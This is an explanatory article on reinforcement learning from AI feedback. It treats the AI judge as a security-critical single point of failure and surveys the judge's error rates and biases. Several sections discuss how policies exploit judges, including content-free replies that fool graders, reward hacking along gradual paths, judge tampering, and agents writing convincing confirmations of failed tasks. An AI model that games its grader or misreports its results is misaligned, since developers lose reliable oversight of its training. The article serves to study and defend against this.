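# A single AI judge as the trusted grader in reinforcement learning from AI feedback

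## How does an AI model become the judge that trains another model?

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is a method of training a language model in which another AI model, rather than a person, decides which answers are good. Companies build language models in two stages, and RLAIF belongs to the second. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across trillions of words of text. This gives it broad knowledge and fluent prose, but no particular tendency to be useful to its users. In the second stage, post-training, developers shape the model's behaviour. Much of that work is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, each answer is scored, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

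A short program can score some tasks by comparing a final number with the known solution or running code against tests. But a program can't score most chatbot requests this way. For example, it can't check whether medical advice is sound or whether a refusal was tactful. The usual solution has been reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and training pushes the model toward the ones they chose. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) keeps most of this process but replaces some or all of the people with an AI judge, the model whose verdicts set the reward. Papers also call this judge the feedback model, the grader or the verifier.

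### The training loop

Researchers call the model in training the *policy*. Given a prompt x, the policy assigns each possible answer o a probability, written π(o | x), and each reply is a draw from that distribution. The reward r(x, o) is one number for one answer. Training changes the policy's parameters to raise the average reward of its replies.

Chasing the reward alone can carry a model a long way from ordinary language, so many recipes subtract a cost for drifting from the starting model π₀. The quantity to maximize is then

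average of r(x, o) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(o | x) / π₀(o | x)) over answers drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy comes to favour answers that the starting model would almost never have written. The coefficient β sets the price of drift, and the price is often low. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set it to 0.01 with rewards between 0 and 1. Going by the formula, ten units of divergence would then cost a policy a tenth of the reward scale.

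Much recent work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek's researchers published in 2024. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, often 8 or 16, and the judge scores each one. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and, in the standard version, divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's *advantage*. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, within a limit on how far one update can go. If four answers score 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, the average is 0.6, the standard deviation is about 0.21, and the advantages are roughly +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4.

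This means that only score differences within a group affect training. If a judge scores every answer to a prompt 0.1 too high, nothing changes, but if it scores only one of them 0.1 too high, the policy learns something different. When all the scores are identical, the policy learns nothing, so a right-or-wrong checker supplies no gradient when every answer in the group fails, as Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) point out in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. One attraction of an AI judge is that it can still rank the failed answers.

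### Constitutional AI

Anthropic researchers developed the best-known early form of RLAIF. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without any human labels marking answers as harmful. They started with a model trained with human feedback to be helpful but not harmless, so it would also help with harmful requests.

In the first, supervised phase, the researchers gathered 182,831 prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. People wrote 42,496 of them, and a model generated the rest. The helpful model answered each prompt, then went through four rounds of criticizing its answer in light of a written principle and rewriting it. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones. The resulting model was already less harmful, and it served as the starting policy for reinforcement learning.

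In the second phase, the starting policy wrote two answers to each of the 182,831 prompts. The feedback model, typically a plain pretrained language model, then got a multiple-choice question containing the conversation, a principle and the two answers, labelled A and B. The principle was drawn at random for each question from 16 that the researchers had written about harmlessness. One principle was to choose the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

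The probabilities the feedback model assigns to "A" and "B" matter more than its written choice. Bai and colleagues rescaled the two probabilities to add up to one, so 0.30 and 0.10 would become 0.75 and 0.25. They found that these *soft labels* worked much better than hard labels of 1 and 0. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities clustered near 0 and 1, and the researchers got better behaviour by limiting them to between 40 and 60 percent.

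Next, the team fitted a *preference model* to the labels. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, describe one as a language model fine-tuned to give a numerical score to any answer. It scores the two answers of a pair separately, and training adjusts the scores until their difference fits the label. The usual loss is

−[p · log σ(s_A − s_B) + (1 − p) · log σ(s_B − s_A)]

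where p is the soft label for A, s_A and s_B are the scores, and σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For a label of 0.75 the loss is smallest when A scores about 1.1 points above B. Into the same preference model went 135,296 comparisons in which people had chosen the more helpful answer. Harmlessness came from the AI and helpfulness from people.

Reinforcement learning then trained the policy to maximize the preference model's score. It used about 1.28 million prompts, made up of all the earlier ones plus 965,442 new ones that a model had generated. The feedback model had judged each of its 182,831 pairs once, before reinforcement learning began, and it judged none of the answers the policy wrote during reinforcement learning. The preference model scored all of those answers. About three-quarters of the prompts were new to it, and each update moved the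 policy further from the one that had produced the labelled pairs. When Bai and colleagues trained the policy too long, it gave overly harsh replies and used stock phrases of reassurance.

In this *distilled* arrangement, a second model learns to imitate the judge's verdicts, and the policy's reward comes only from that model. As Bai and colleagues note, RLHF works the same way. Its reward also comes from a preference model, and people only label the data used to train that model.

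### Judges that read every answer

Training can also skip the preference model. In this *direct* arrangement, the AI judge grades every answer the policy produces during training, and the grade is the reward. In the simplest version, the judge gives each answer a score from 1 to 10. In a newer version that is now common, the judge follows a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria, and marks each one as met or unmet.

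Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use the plainest formula:

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. In one of the paper's examples, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The textbook formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150, since correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous. The rubric has seven criteria, and in training the two essential ones have a weight of 1.0 each, the three important ones 0.7 each and the optional one 0.3. The last criterion covers the pitfall of failing to warn about overcorrection and has a weight of 0.9. The weights add up to 5.3.

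Suppose an answer applies the formula and uses the patient's data correctly, but then recommends the full 780. It earns 1.0 + 0.7, for a reward of 0.32. Another important criterion requires the steps of the calculation and then the reduced dose. The answer shows the steps but never reduces the dose, so a strict judge gives no credit for that criterion. A lenient judge that credits the half-met criterion raises the reward to 0.45, and GRPO will train the model on that higher reward as if the answer were better.

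Some rubrics also list things that an answer should avoid and give them negative weights. Mahmoud and colleagues handle these by paying out when the fault is absent:

r = [Σ₊ wₖgₖ + Σ₋ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ)] / Σ |wₖ|

The first sum runs over the positive criteria and the second over the negative ones, and gₖ is the judge's yes or no. The reward again lies between 0 and 1.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score, which worked better than the weighted sum. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, this version beat the rubric-free 1-to-10 judge by up to a relative 31 percent. However, GPT-4o-mini was both the judge in training and the grader of that test, so part of the gain could come from a better fit to its grading tendencies. The relative gain was smaller, up to 7 percent, on a multiple-choice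 science test with fixed answers.

Judges can also compare answers. In one method that *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) uses as a baseline for long research reports, the judge compares every pair of answers to the same prompt, and an answer's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. For a group of 16 answers, this takes 120 comparisons, while grading each answer separately would take 16 calls.

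The policy or a copy of it can judge the policy's own answers, whichever form the verdict takes. This is called *self-judging*. In *Grad2Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) use a frozen copy of the starting policy as the judge. They argue that language models are often better at telling good answers from bad than at writing good ones, and that a frozen judge keeps the feedback stable while the policy changes.

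### What laboratories do now

DeepSeek went further than a frozen copy and used the model being trained as its own judge. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, post-training used simple rule-based checks and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For the rest, the developers dropped the usual preference models, wrote rubric-guided training data and let the policy act as the judge, which they call a Generative Reward Model. Reinforcement learning trained the model's judging along with its answering. Because both use the same parameters, an update that changes how the model answers can also change how it grades. The report describes the scoring as highly robust and says that a minimal set of human annotations was enough, but it gives no figures for either claim. The developers trained specialist models for separate domains this way and then distilled them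 into the final model, so the judge's influence on the released system is indirect.

The Chinese lab Moonshot also relies on self-judging. *Kimi K2*, the paper on its model of that name, describes a "self-critique rubric reward", in which the model evaluates its own outputs to generate preference signals. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, the model does this by comparing outputs in pairs. For the later Kimi K3, they describe an agentic judge that works through several steps on its own, first writing a rubric and then ranking the candidate answers in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. They say that neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek reports whether its judge's scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80 percent of the answers rated 0.8 are good.

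*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) describes RLLM, a method that first trains a language model to judge, using problems where a program can check its verdicts. The judge then compares several of the policy's answers at a time, and these comparisons become the reward. A judge trained on the policy's own answers gave better results than larger models that were only prompted to judge, including GPT-OSS-120B. The same method works for mathematics and for instruction-following, where no answer key exists.

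It is hard to establish how widespread this is. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the technical reports of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, but notes that the labs often document these criteria only in part. GLM-5's criteria for chat and role-play include expressiveness, creativity and consistency over long dialogues.

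### Counting the verdicts

A direct judge can grade about a million answers in one modest training run. According to the published hyperparameters, the medical runs of Mahmoud and colleagues made five passes through 12,519 training prompts and sampled 16 answers per prompt on each pass. The judge therefore graded 1,001,520 answers per run, each in a single call that returned a yes or no for every criterion in the rubric. The researchers counted 12,956 criteria across 500 prompts, or about 26 per prompt. If that average holds for the training set, the judge gave around 26 million verdicts. The run trained a policy of only 7 billion parameters on 16 graphics processors in about a day and a half, so the judge graded nearly eight answers a second. A person who took one minute per answer, which is quick for 26 criteria, would need about eight years of full-time work.

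Cost is not much of an obstacle to using an AI judge. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small run in which a commercial model judged the answers for about $12 over 50 training steps. Each step had 32 prompts with 8 answers per prompt, so the run produced 12,800 answers, judged at roughly a tenth of a cent each. Stronger judges cost more, which Mahmoud and colleagues cite as part of the reason weak, cheap ones remain common.

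People still take part, mostly before the run begins, when they write the principles. Bai and colleagues call their choice of 16 principles "fairly ad hoc" and think a wider group of stakeholders should redo it. Kundu and colleagues cut the constitution to one principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", and got an assistant almost as harmless as one trained on more specific rules. They also noted the drawback that a shorter constitution leaves more of the moral judgement to an opaque model.

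People also label some of the data, such as the helpfulness comparisons in Constitutional AI, and supply reference answers. For rubrics, having reference answers may matter more than whether a person or a model writes the rubric. In one experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, policies scored 34.8 percent on HealthBench when trained with human-written rubrics, 35.9 percent with rubrics a model drafted from reference answers, and 32.0 percent with rubrics a model drafted without them.

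Finally, people audit the results, but on a small scale. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers make about 18,000 comparisons between 24 saved versions of their models. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their judges against about 3,200 verdicts from medical experts, roughly one for every 8,000 that the judge issued in a single medical run. Those experts were marking answers by older GPT-4 models, not any of the million answers that the policy wrote in training.

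## Why treat the judge as a single point of failure?

When Mahmoud and colleagues trained their medical policy, one judge supplied the whole reward for about a million answers, and no person checked its verdicts before they were used in training. Engineers call such a part a *single point of failure* because the whole system fails if it does, even if every other part works. Computer security has a long literature on such parts, because a shared computer also relies on one mechanism to decide what each user may do.

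### Reference monitors and trusted parts

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Locked rooms and protected lines could keep outsiders away but did not protect against a malicious user with a legitimate account. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) reported an expert panel's recommendation to build the system around a *reference monitor*. Whenever a program tries to reach a file, a device or another program, the monitor checks whether the user is allowed that kind of access to it, and blocks the attempt if not.

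The part of the machine that does the checking must meet three conditions. It must be tamper-proof, since a user who can alter it can switch it off. It must run on every access, because any program allowed to skip the check becomes part of the security mechanism and must meet the same conditions. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, or nobody can know that it works in every case.

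Anderson then applied the conditions to Honeywell's HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But a program that needed to read or write data had to call the operating system, most of which ran without that restriction, so the check did not cover every access. If the operating system itself counts as the monitor, then the monitor had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it more than once.

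*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) recommends keeping a protection mechanism as simple and small as possible, a principle it calls *economy of mechanism*. Users run into ordinary bugs and report them, but a flaw that opens a forbidden route can go unnoticed for years because people doing normal work never try that route. Finding such a flaw takes line-by-line inspection, which is only feasible for a small mechanism.

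A system's *trusted computing base* is everything that has to work for the system to be secure. Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992), in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, contrast it with the much larger part that can misbehave without harming security. For example, anyone can store or forward a digitally signed message, because the recipient checks the signature, which would reveal a forgery. The checking program and the keys belong to the trusted base, while the storage and the network don't. Lampson and colleagues also want systems to be *fail-secure*, meaning that a failure in an untrusted part may make the system refuse access it should have granted, but never grant access it should have refused.

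RLAIF needs to protect the link between reward and quality. The trusted base includes the judge, its instructions, the rubric, any reference answers and the code that turns the judge's reply into a number. The policy is outside the trusted base because the judge checks its answers. Self-judging breaks this separation, most of all in DeepSeek-V4, where an update to the policy can also change the judge.

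An AI judge can also harm training by scoring answers either too high or too low. If it praises a bad answer, the policy learns to write more answers like it, and if it marks down a good one, the policy learns to write fewer like that. Under GRPO, the harmless failure is to give every answer in a group the same score, because the policy then learns nothing from that group.

### The judge against Anderson's conditions

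A direct judge comes close to checking everything, because it scores every answer the policy writes in training. But it checks only the qualities that its instructions or rubric cover, and the finished model answers its users with no judge in between. Distilled pipelines are further from the standard, because the answers go to a preference model instead of the judge. By Anderson's rule, the preference model is then part of the security mechanism and has to meet the conditions too. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted designers to be sceptical of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. A preference model takes a bigger shortcut, since it estimates the judge's verdict on answers the judge never saw.

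A policy can't edit the parameters of a separate, frozen judge, but the wording of its answers can still sway the verdict. A classical monitor handles requests with a few fixed fields (who is asking, for which object, to do what), whereas an AI judge reads the policy's whole answer as text, alongside the judge's instructions. Whether the judge is tamper-proof therefore depends on whether swaying it through an answer counts as tampering.

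How far a policy could exploit the judge depends on how much information about the judge reaches it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, describes a range from a rough idea of how the evaluation works to full access to the evaluator's weights and code. The ability to submit queries falls in between. An ordinary policy has roughly this ability in training, because it writes answers and the scores come back as updates. A self-judging policy is closer to full access, because it shares its weights with the judge or started from the same ones.

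An AI judge fails the condition on size. GPT-OSS-120B, which Aggarwal and colleagues tried as a prompted judge, has around 120 billion parameters, or at least 400,000 for every instruction in GCOS III. Reading them would not help much either, because a single parameter has no meaning that a reader could check the way a programmer can work out what one instruction does. Anderson also wanted a formal model of what the system should allow, so that people could show that the finished program matched it, but nobody has a formal model of a good answer to a medical question.

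That leaves testing, and Anderson had little faith in it. "Tiger teams", groups that try to break into a system, can show that it has flaws. But if a team finds none, Anderson wrote, the system's security remains unknown.

The comparison with a reference monitor has limits, because one wrongly granted request can leak a secret for good, while one wrongly rewarded answer changes the policy's parameters only slightly, and later answers can reverse the change. An AI judge can therefore make some mistakes, as long as they don't repeatedly push the policy in the same direction. Testing the model with a different grader before release can also keep a bad judge from ruining the released model. This second check is easy to lose, as it was on HealthBench when Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as both judge and test grader. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of *separation of privilege* applies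 here, since a lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, provided that different people hold the keys.

### What average accuracy misses

Developers usually describe a judge by its *average-case accuracy*, the share of right verdicts on a fixed set of test answers. Its *worst-case accuracy*, which is how well it does on the inputs that are hardest for it, can be much lower. Nicholas Carlini's talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* gives the example of two pictures of a cat that look the same to a person. An image classifier labels one correctly but labels the other guacamole with 99 percent confidence.

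A system that is very good on average can still have weaknesses that an opponent can exploit. FAR.AI researchers trained an opponent purely to beat KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. The opponent won 97 percent of the time, although its training took less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

Random testing can miss such weaknesses completely. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an extreme example in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A system takes one-kilobyte inputs, and 10¹⁰⁰ of the roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs make it misbehave. Testing a billion random inputs a second would not find a bad one before the end of the universe, but someone who understands the system may be able to construct one.

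A much milder case is enough to cause trouble in training. Suppose a judge gives full marks to any answer with some odd feature, and the starting policy writes such an answer once in 100,000 tries. If p is that rate, a set of n independent answers contains at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A test set of 1,000 answers has about a 1 percent chance of including one with the flaw. A training run of a million answers will include p × n = 10 of them on average, and the chance that it includes none is about 1 in 22,000. A developer would need to test about 300,000 answers to have a 95 percent chance of including even one. Even if each of the 3,200 expert verdicts that Mahmoud and colleagues used had concerned a different answer, the chance of including one with the flaw would have been only about 3 percent.

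If the judge is otherwise right 95 percent of the time, the flaw lowers its average accuracy by only about 0.001 of a percentage point. If a flawed answer did turn up among the 1,000, it would be one of about fifty mistakes, with nothing to mark it as the important one. The rate would also rise from one in 100,000 during training, because training makes rewarded answers more common.

### Errors, exploitation and tampering

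A judge can make mistakes without being tricked, as the lenient judge did in the sodium bicarbonate example. Such errors exist before training starts, and a decent sample of answers will reveal the common ones.

*Exploitation* begins when the policy's answers shift toward the ones that the judge misgrades. The judge has not changed, so a developer who retests it on last month's answers will see no problem. The developer needs someone to check the judge's grades on fresh answers from the current policy.

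*Tampering* happens when someone alters the judge, its training data, its instructions or the code that passes on its scores, so that it favours something that person chose. Anderson called this kind of weakness a *trap door*, which someone hides in the software during construction or maintenance and a malicious user activates later. Testing is a weak defence because the person who planted the flaw also chose when it would show. Instead of relying on tests, the panel wanted people with security clearance to write the security functions in a secure environment, keep them in one or a few modules, and have someone vouch for the compilers. For an AI judge, the equivalent would be tight control over who can change it and a record of every change.

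The three can overlap. A policy can learn to exploit a planted weakness as easily as an accidental one, since the reward is the same either way. If many developers use the same open-weight model as their judge, one flaw in it affects all of their policies. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to minimize any mechanism that all users depend on, because it has to satisfy every one of them.

### Does training act like an adversary?

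Treating exploitation as a security problem makes the most sense if something is putting pressure on the judge's weak spots. *The Security Mindset* (Schneier, 2008) describes the habit of thought behind this, which is to look for ways to make things fail, whereas good engineers think about how to make them work. Schneier and a friend once opened a toy ant farm and found a card to mail in with an address to receive the ants. The friend was surprised that ants came by post, while Schneier noticed that the company would send a tube of live ants to anyone you named.

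In Yudkowsky's MIRI dialogue, the security expert explains that optimization matters more than the adversary. A system is hard to secure when some force steadily selects for inputs that make it misbehave, whether or not that force has a mind.

RLAIF can push a model toward its judge's errors as well as toward better answers. The judge's score can be written as r = q + e, where q is the answer's true quality and e is the judge's error. Training raises the average of r without separating q from e, so an extra tenth of a point has the same effect on the answer's advantage whether it comes from a better answer or a judging mistake. The FAR.AI researchers write that when a learned model supplies the feedback, exploiting it "is part of the training objective". They subjectively rate the risk of exploitation as high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward and low to medium for imitation learning,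 in which a model copies demonstrations and gains little by fooling a grader.

The weakness in this argument is that gradient descent, the procedure that updates the policy, cannot study the judge or plan an attack on it. It can only make answers that the policy has already written more or less likely. A human attacker could guess at the judge's blind spots and write something that no ordinary policy would produce. In training, an answer that never comes up never earns a reward, however badly the judge would have graded it. Yudkowsky's kilobyte example supports the objection, because random sampling never found the bad inputs. The FAR.AI researchers also concede that the adversary may in practice be "a relatively stupid optimization process".

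If an answer that exploits a flaw in the judge starts with a probability of one in a billion, a million samples have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of including it, as long as the policy doesn't change. But training changes the policy, and can make such an answer more likely in steps. If an odd phrase raises the score a little and a stronger version raises it more, rewarding the mild version can make the strong one more likely. An answer that was almost impossible at the start may then be common by the end. The policy probably won't find a flaw that has no such path leading to it.

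The policy can exploit the judge along those paths without intending to. The opponent that beat KataGo was also produced by training, but it could succeed only by beating KataGo. In RLAIF, the policy can also raise its score by writing better answers, and when developers penalize drift, the penalty reduces the reward for strange answers.

A judge therefore needs something between average-case and worst-case accuracy. It has to be right about the answers the policy writes over the whole run, including late ones that may look little like the test set. Demanding worst-case accuracy would rule out AI judges. As of 2023, the FAR.AI researchers knew of no machine learning system for a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack, and they gave a 35 percent chance that nobody would ever solve the problem. Even the security expert Bruce Schneier warns, in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes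 Us Nuts, Not Safe* (2010), that thinking only about the worst case brings its own blindness.

Alex Turner, in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural", and thinks there are plausible ways to train a good model without it. Turner worries that a model that cares only about its grade would have a reason to search for the grader's mistakes. If training did produce a model like that, it would be much less reassuring that gradient descent has no intent, because the model itself could look for the judge's mistakes, including ones that none of its earlier answers had come near.

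## What mistakes does an AI judge make before training pushes on it?

Researchers measure a judge's starting errors by having it grade a fixed set of answers and comparing its verdicts with a source they trust more, such as an answer key, human experts or stronger models. A *false positive* is a wrong or bad answer that the judge accepts, and a *false negative* is a right or good one that it rejects. Papers usually calculate the false-positive rate as a share of the wrong answers and the false-negative rate as a share of the right ones, but some divide by all verdicts instead, which gives smaller numbers.

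### Rubric judges against a stronger panel

Before training their policies, Mahmoud and colleagues compared several candidate judges. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the small model they planned to train, answered 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts, and each candidate marked the rubric criteria as met or unmet. The researchers compared these marks with the majority vote of a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). In the table, "FP" is the percentage of all marks where the candidate gave credit and the panel did not, and "FN" is the percentage where the panel gave credit and the candidate did not.

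| Judge | Agreement, medicine | Agreement, science | FP, medicine | FP, science | FN, medicine | FN, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 92.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4 | 90.8 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 75.8 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 67.5 | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

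On a medical answer with 26 criteria, about the average for these rubrics, GPT-5 would wrongly pass roughly one criterion, GPT-4o-mini nearly three and Qwen3-30B-A3B almost ten. The table gives these errors as a share of all marks, which understates how often a judge passes a criterion that the answer fails. If the panel found half the criteria unmet, GPT-4o-mini wrongly passed about a fifth of the unmet ones in medicine and two-fifths in science.

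GPT-4o-mini's false positives nearly doubled from medicine to science, while those of GPT-5 and the two GPT-OSS models barely changed. A developer who had tested GPT-4o-mini only on medical answers would not have seen this increase.

The panel can also be wrong. Its members agree with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another, with a macro-F1 of about 79 to 81. This score weighs met and unmet criteria equally, and 100 is perfect. Some of GPT-5's high agreement may also come from mistakes it shares with GPT-5.4, which is from the same developer.

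Mahmoud and colleagues gathered 53,447 cases from their training runs in which the judge gave credit and all three panel members refused it. GPT-5.4 described each mistake in a sentence, and the researchers grouped the descriptions. In 36 percent of cases, the criterion asked for several things and the answer supplied only some, like the sodium bicarbonate answer that showed its steps but never reduced the dose. In 35 percent, the judge credited something the answer never stated, for example by inferring a claim from the context. In the other 29 percent, the answer covered the right topic or a related idea but not the specific point.

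GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. A stronger judge therefore seems to make the same kinds of mistakes, but fewer of them. However, the grouping relies on descriptions by one model, which was also on the panel.

### A lean towards accepting

All five judges gave undeserved credit more often than they withheld deserved credit. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers, found the same tendency in language-model judges generally. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, one such judge had 33.6 percent false positives and 16.2 percent false negatives, while a rule-based checker had no false positives and 10.4 percent false negatives. Rule-based checkers often reject correct answers because of their notation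 or format.

How much harm a lenient judge does depends on how often the policy is right. If a is the share of right answers, then the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

(1 − a) · FPR / [(1 − a) · FPR + a · (1 − FNR)]

where FPR and FNR are the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates. With the MATH-500 figures, a policy that is right 80 percent of the time would have about 9 percent wrong answers among its accepted ones. For a policy that is right 20 percent of the time, the figure would be about 62 percent. The same judge would then be rewarding mostly wrong answers.

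Some judges instead reject right answers more often than they accept wrong ones. AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, accepted only 2.0 percent of wrong answers but rejected 39.2 percent of right ones. However, the wrong answers in that test were artificial and may have been easier to spot than a model's natural mistakes. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a checker is too strict or too lenient depends on what it tests and who built it.

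Error rates also depend on how hard the questions are and which model wrote the answers. One judge without reference answers rejected 49 percent of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but 0.6 percent of those to the easiest quarter. The share of wrong answers it caught fell from 68 to 17 percent as the models writing the answers got stronger. An error rate measured on a weak model's answers may therefore be far too low for a stronger policy.

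Judges of AI agents face a similar problem, because an agent can write a polished confirmation of a booking that failed. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter model was both the customer-service agent and the judge of its runs. The judge could see the actions and tool results but not the database that determined success. With generic instructions, it passed 17.3 percent of the failed runs.

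An automatic search then rewrote the judge's instructions, using runs whose true outcomes were known. On new runs, the rate fell to 11.5 percent. The improvement is tentative because the two versions differed on only three runs and their overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

### Plausible answers and correct answers

Many judges in RLAIF are *reference-free*, meaning they see the question and the answer but no correct solution. Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that such a judge rates how plausible an answer looks rather than whether it is right. Seeing that a solution looks reasonable is often easier than checking it, so many plausible wrong answers can pass.

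Zhou had Qwen3-4B answer 1,319 grade-school mathematics questions in a format that suppressed its reasoning. This deliberately lowered its accuracy to 20.9 percent. The same model then judged the answers, without a key, and accepted 96.4 percent of the right ones and 65.1 percent of the wrong ones. The overall pass rate was therefore

0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 ≈ 0.716

The judge passed about 72 percent of the answers although only 21 percent were right, and nearly three-quarters of those it passed were wrong. These figures come from before any training on the judge's verdicts.

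Larger models and models from other developers had the same problem. Qwen3-8B accepted 59 percent of the same wrong answers, Qwen3-14B 57 percent, Llama-3.1-8B 48 percent and Gemma-3-12B 76 percent. These are small models, and the answer format was artificial. But when Qwen3-1.7B wrote programs with its reasoning left on and then judged them, it still accepted about 45 percent of the wrong ones.

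The most informative test varied how the judge reached its verdict. When the prompt told the judge to recompute the solution, it still accepted 71.9 percent of wrong answers. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the policy's, the rate fell to 1.2 percent, although the policy's answer was in view both times. Zhou attributes the difference to *anchoring*, meaning that the answer shown to the recomputing judge influenced its own solution.

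The remedy works because a judge that solves the problem independently, and accepts only answers that exactly match its own, passes a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7 percent here. This protection requires a question the judge can solve and a short answer it can match. Medical advice and long research reports have no short answer to match, and developers most need an AI judge for tasks like these.

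### Judges that hold the answer key

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that some judges make mistakes even when they have a reference answer, which should make judging much easier because they only have to compare two answers. Judges were given a question, its reference answer and a reply with no content, such as a single punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase with no solution after it, so the correct verdict was always no. The study tried ten such replies on five sets of questions.

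According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6 percent on average across the replies and question sets, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8 percent, GPT-4o 14.6 percent and OpenAI's o1 6.0 percent. Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 0.7 percent on the one question set that mixes many subjects. Larger judges were not reliably safer. On that same set, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 51.4 percent, while the 7-billion-parameter version accepted 9.0 percent.

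Ordinary accuracy tests can miss this weakness because the answers in them usually contain an attempted solution. Another team had trusted Qwen2.5-72B to label 160,000 training examples for a smaller judge. Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem only when a training run that used the same model as its judge collapsed into empty replies.

They then retrained two smaller models on the 160,000 examples plus 20,000 truncated answers labelled wrong. The false-positive rate on the content-free replies fell to near zero, and the smaller of the two still agreed closely with human graders on ordinary answers. The test replies were not in the training data but were of the same kind, so the result does not show that the new judges resist other tricks. Asking the judge to reason step by step, or taking a majority vote over several of its verdicts, did not reliably help.

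### Order, length and self-preference

Some errors come from features unrelated to quality. The order in which a judge sees two answers is the easiest to test, since researchers can swap them and ask again. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a benchmark in which models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Swapping the proposals changed the probability models gave to their preference by up to 25 percentage points, so a model that was 60 percent sure of one proposal could end up favouring the other.

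Averaging over both orders removes the direct effect of order. Baig and colleagues did this before scoring the models, but the models most sensitive to order still tended to do worse on the benchmark. Averaging also doubles the number of judge calls in training.

There is less evidence on length bias and self-preference. Quinn and colleagues list a preference for long, fluent and confident answers, and for a model's own writing, among the known biases of AI judges, but they measure neither separately. Zhou's results give some indirect evidence on length. After training against the judge, the wrong answers it accepted were shorter on average than before, so length was not why it accepted them.

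Qwen3-4B did not especially favour its own answers, since Gemma-3-12B accepted more of Qwen's wrong answers than Qwen did. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 13 percent of its own wrong answers but 48 percent of Qwen's. Llama's and Qwen's answers differed, so this comparison is weak evidence against self-preference. A proper test would give one judge its own answers and another model's answers of equal quality.

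### Choosing between research proposals

The TASTE benchmark also includes a task that current judges can barely do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. They treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer.

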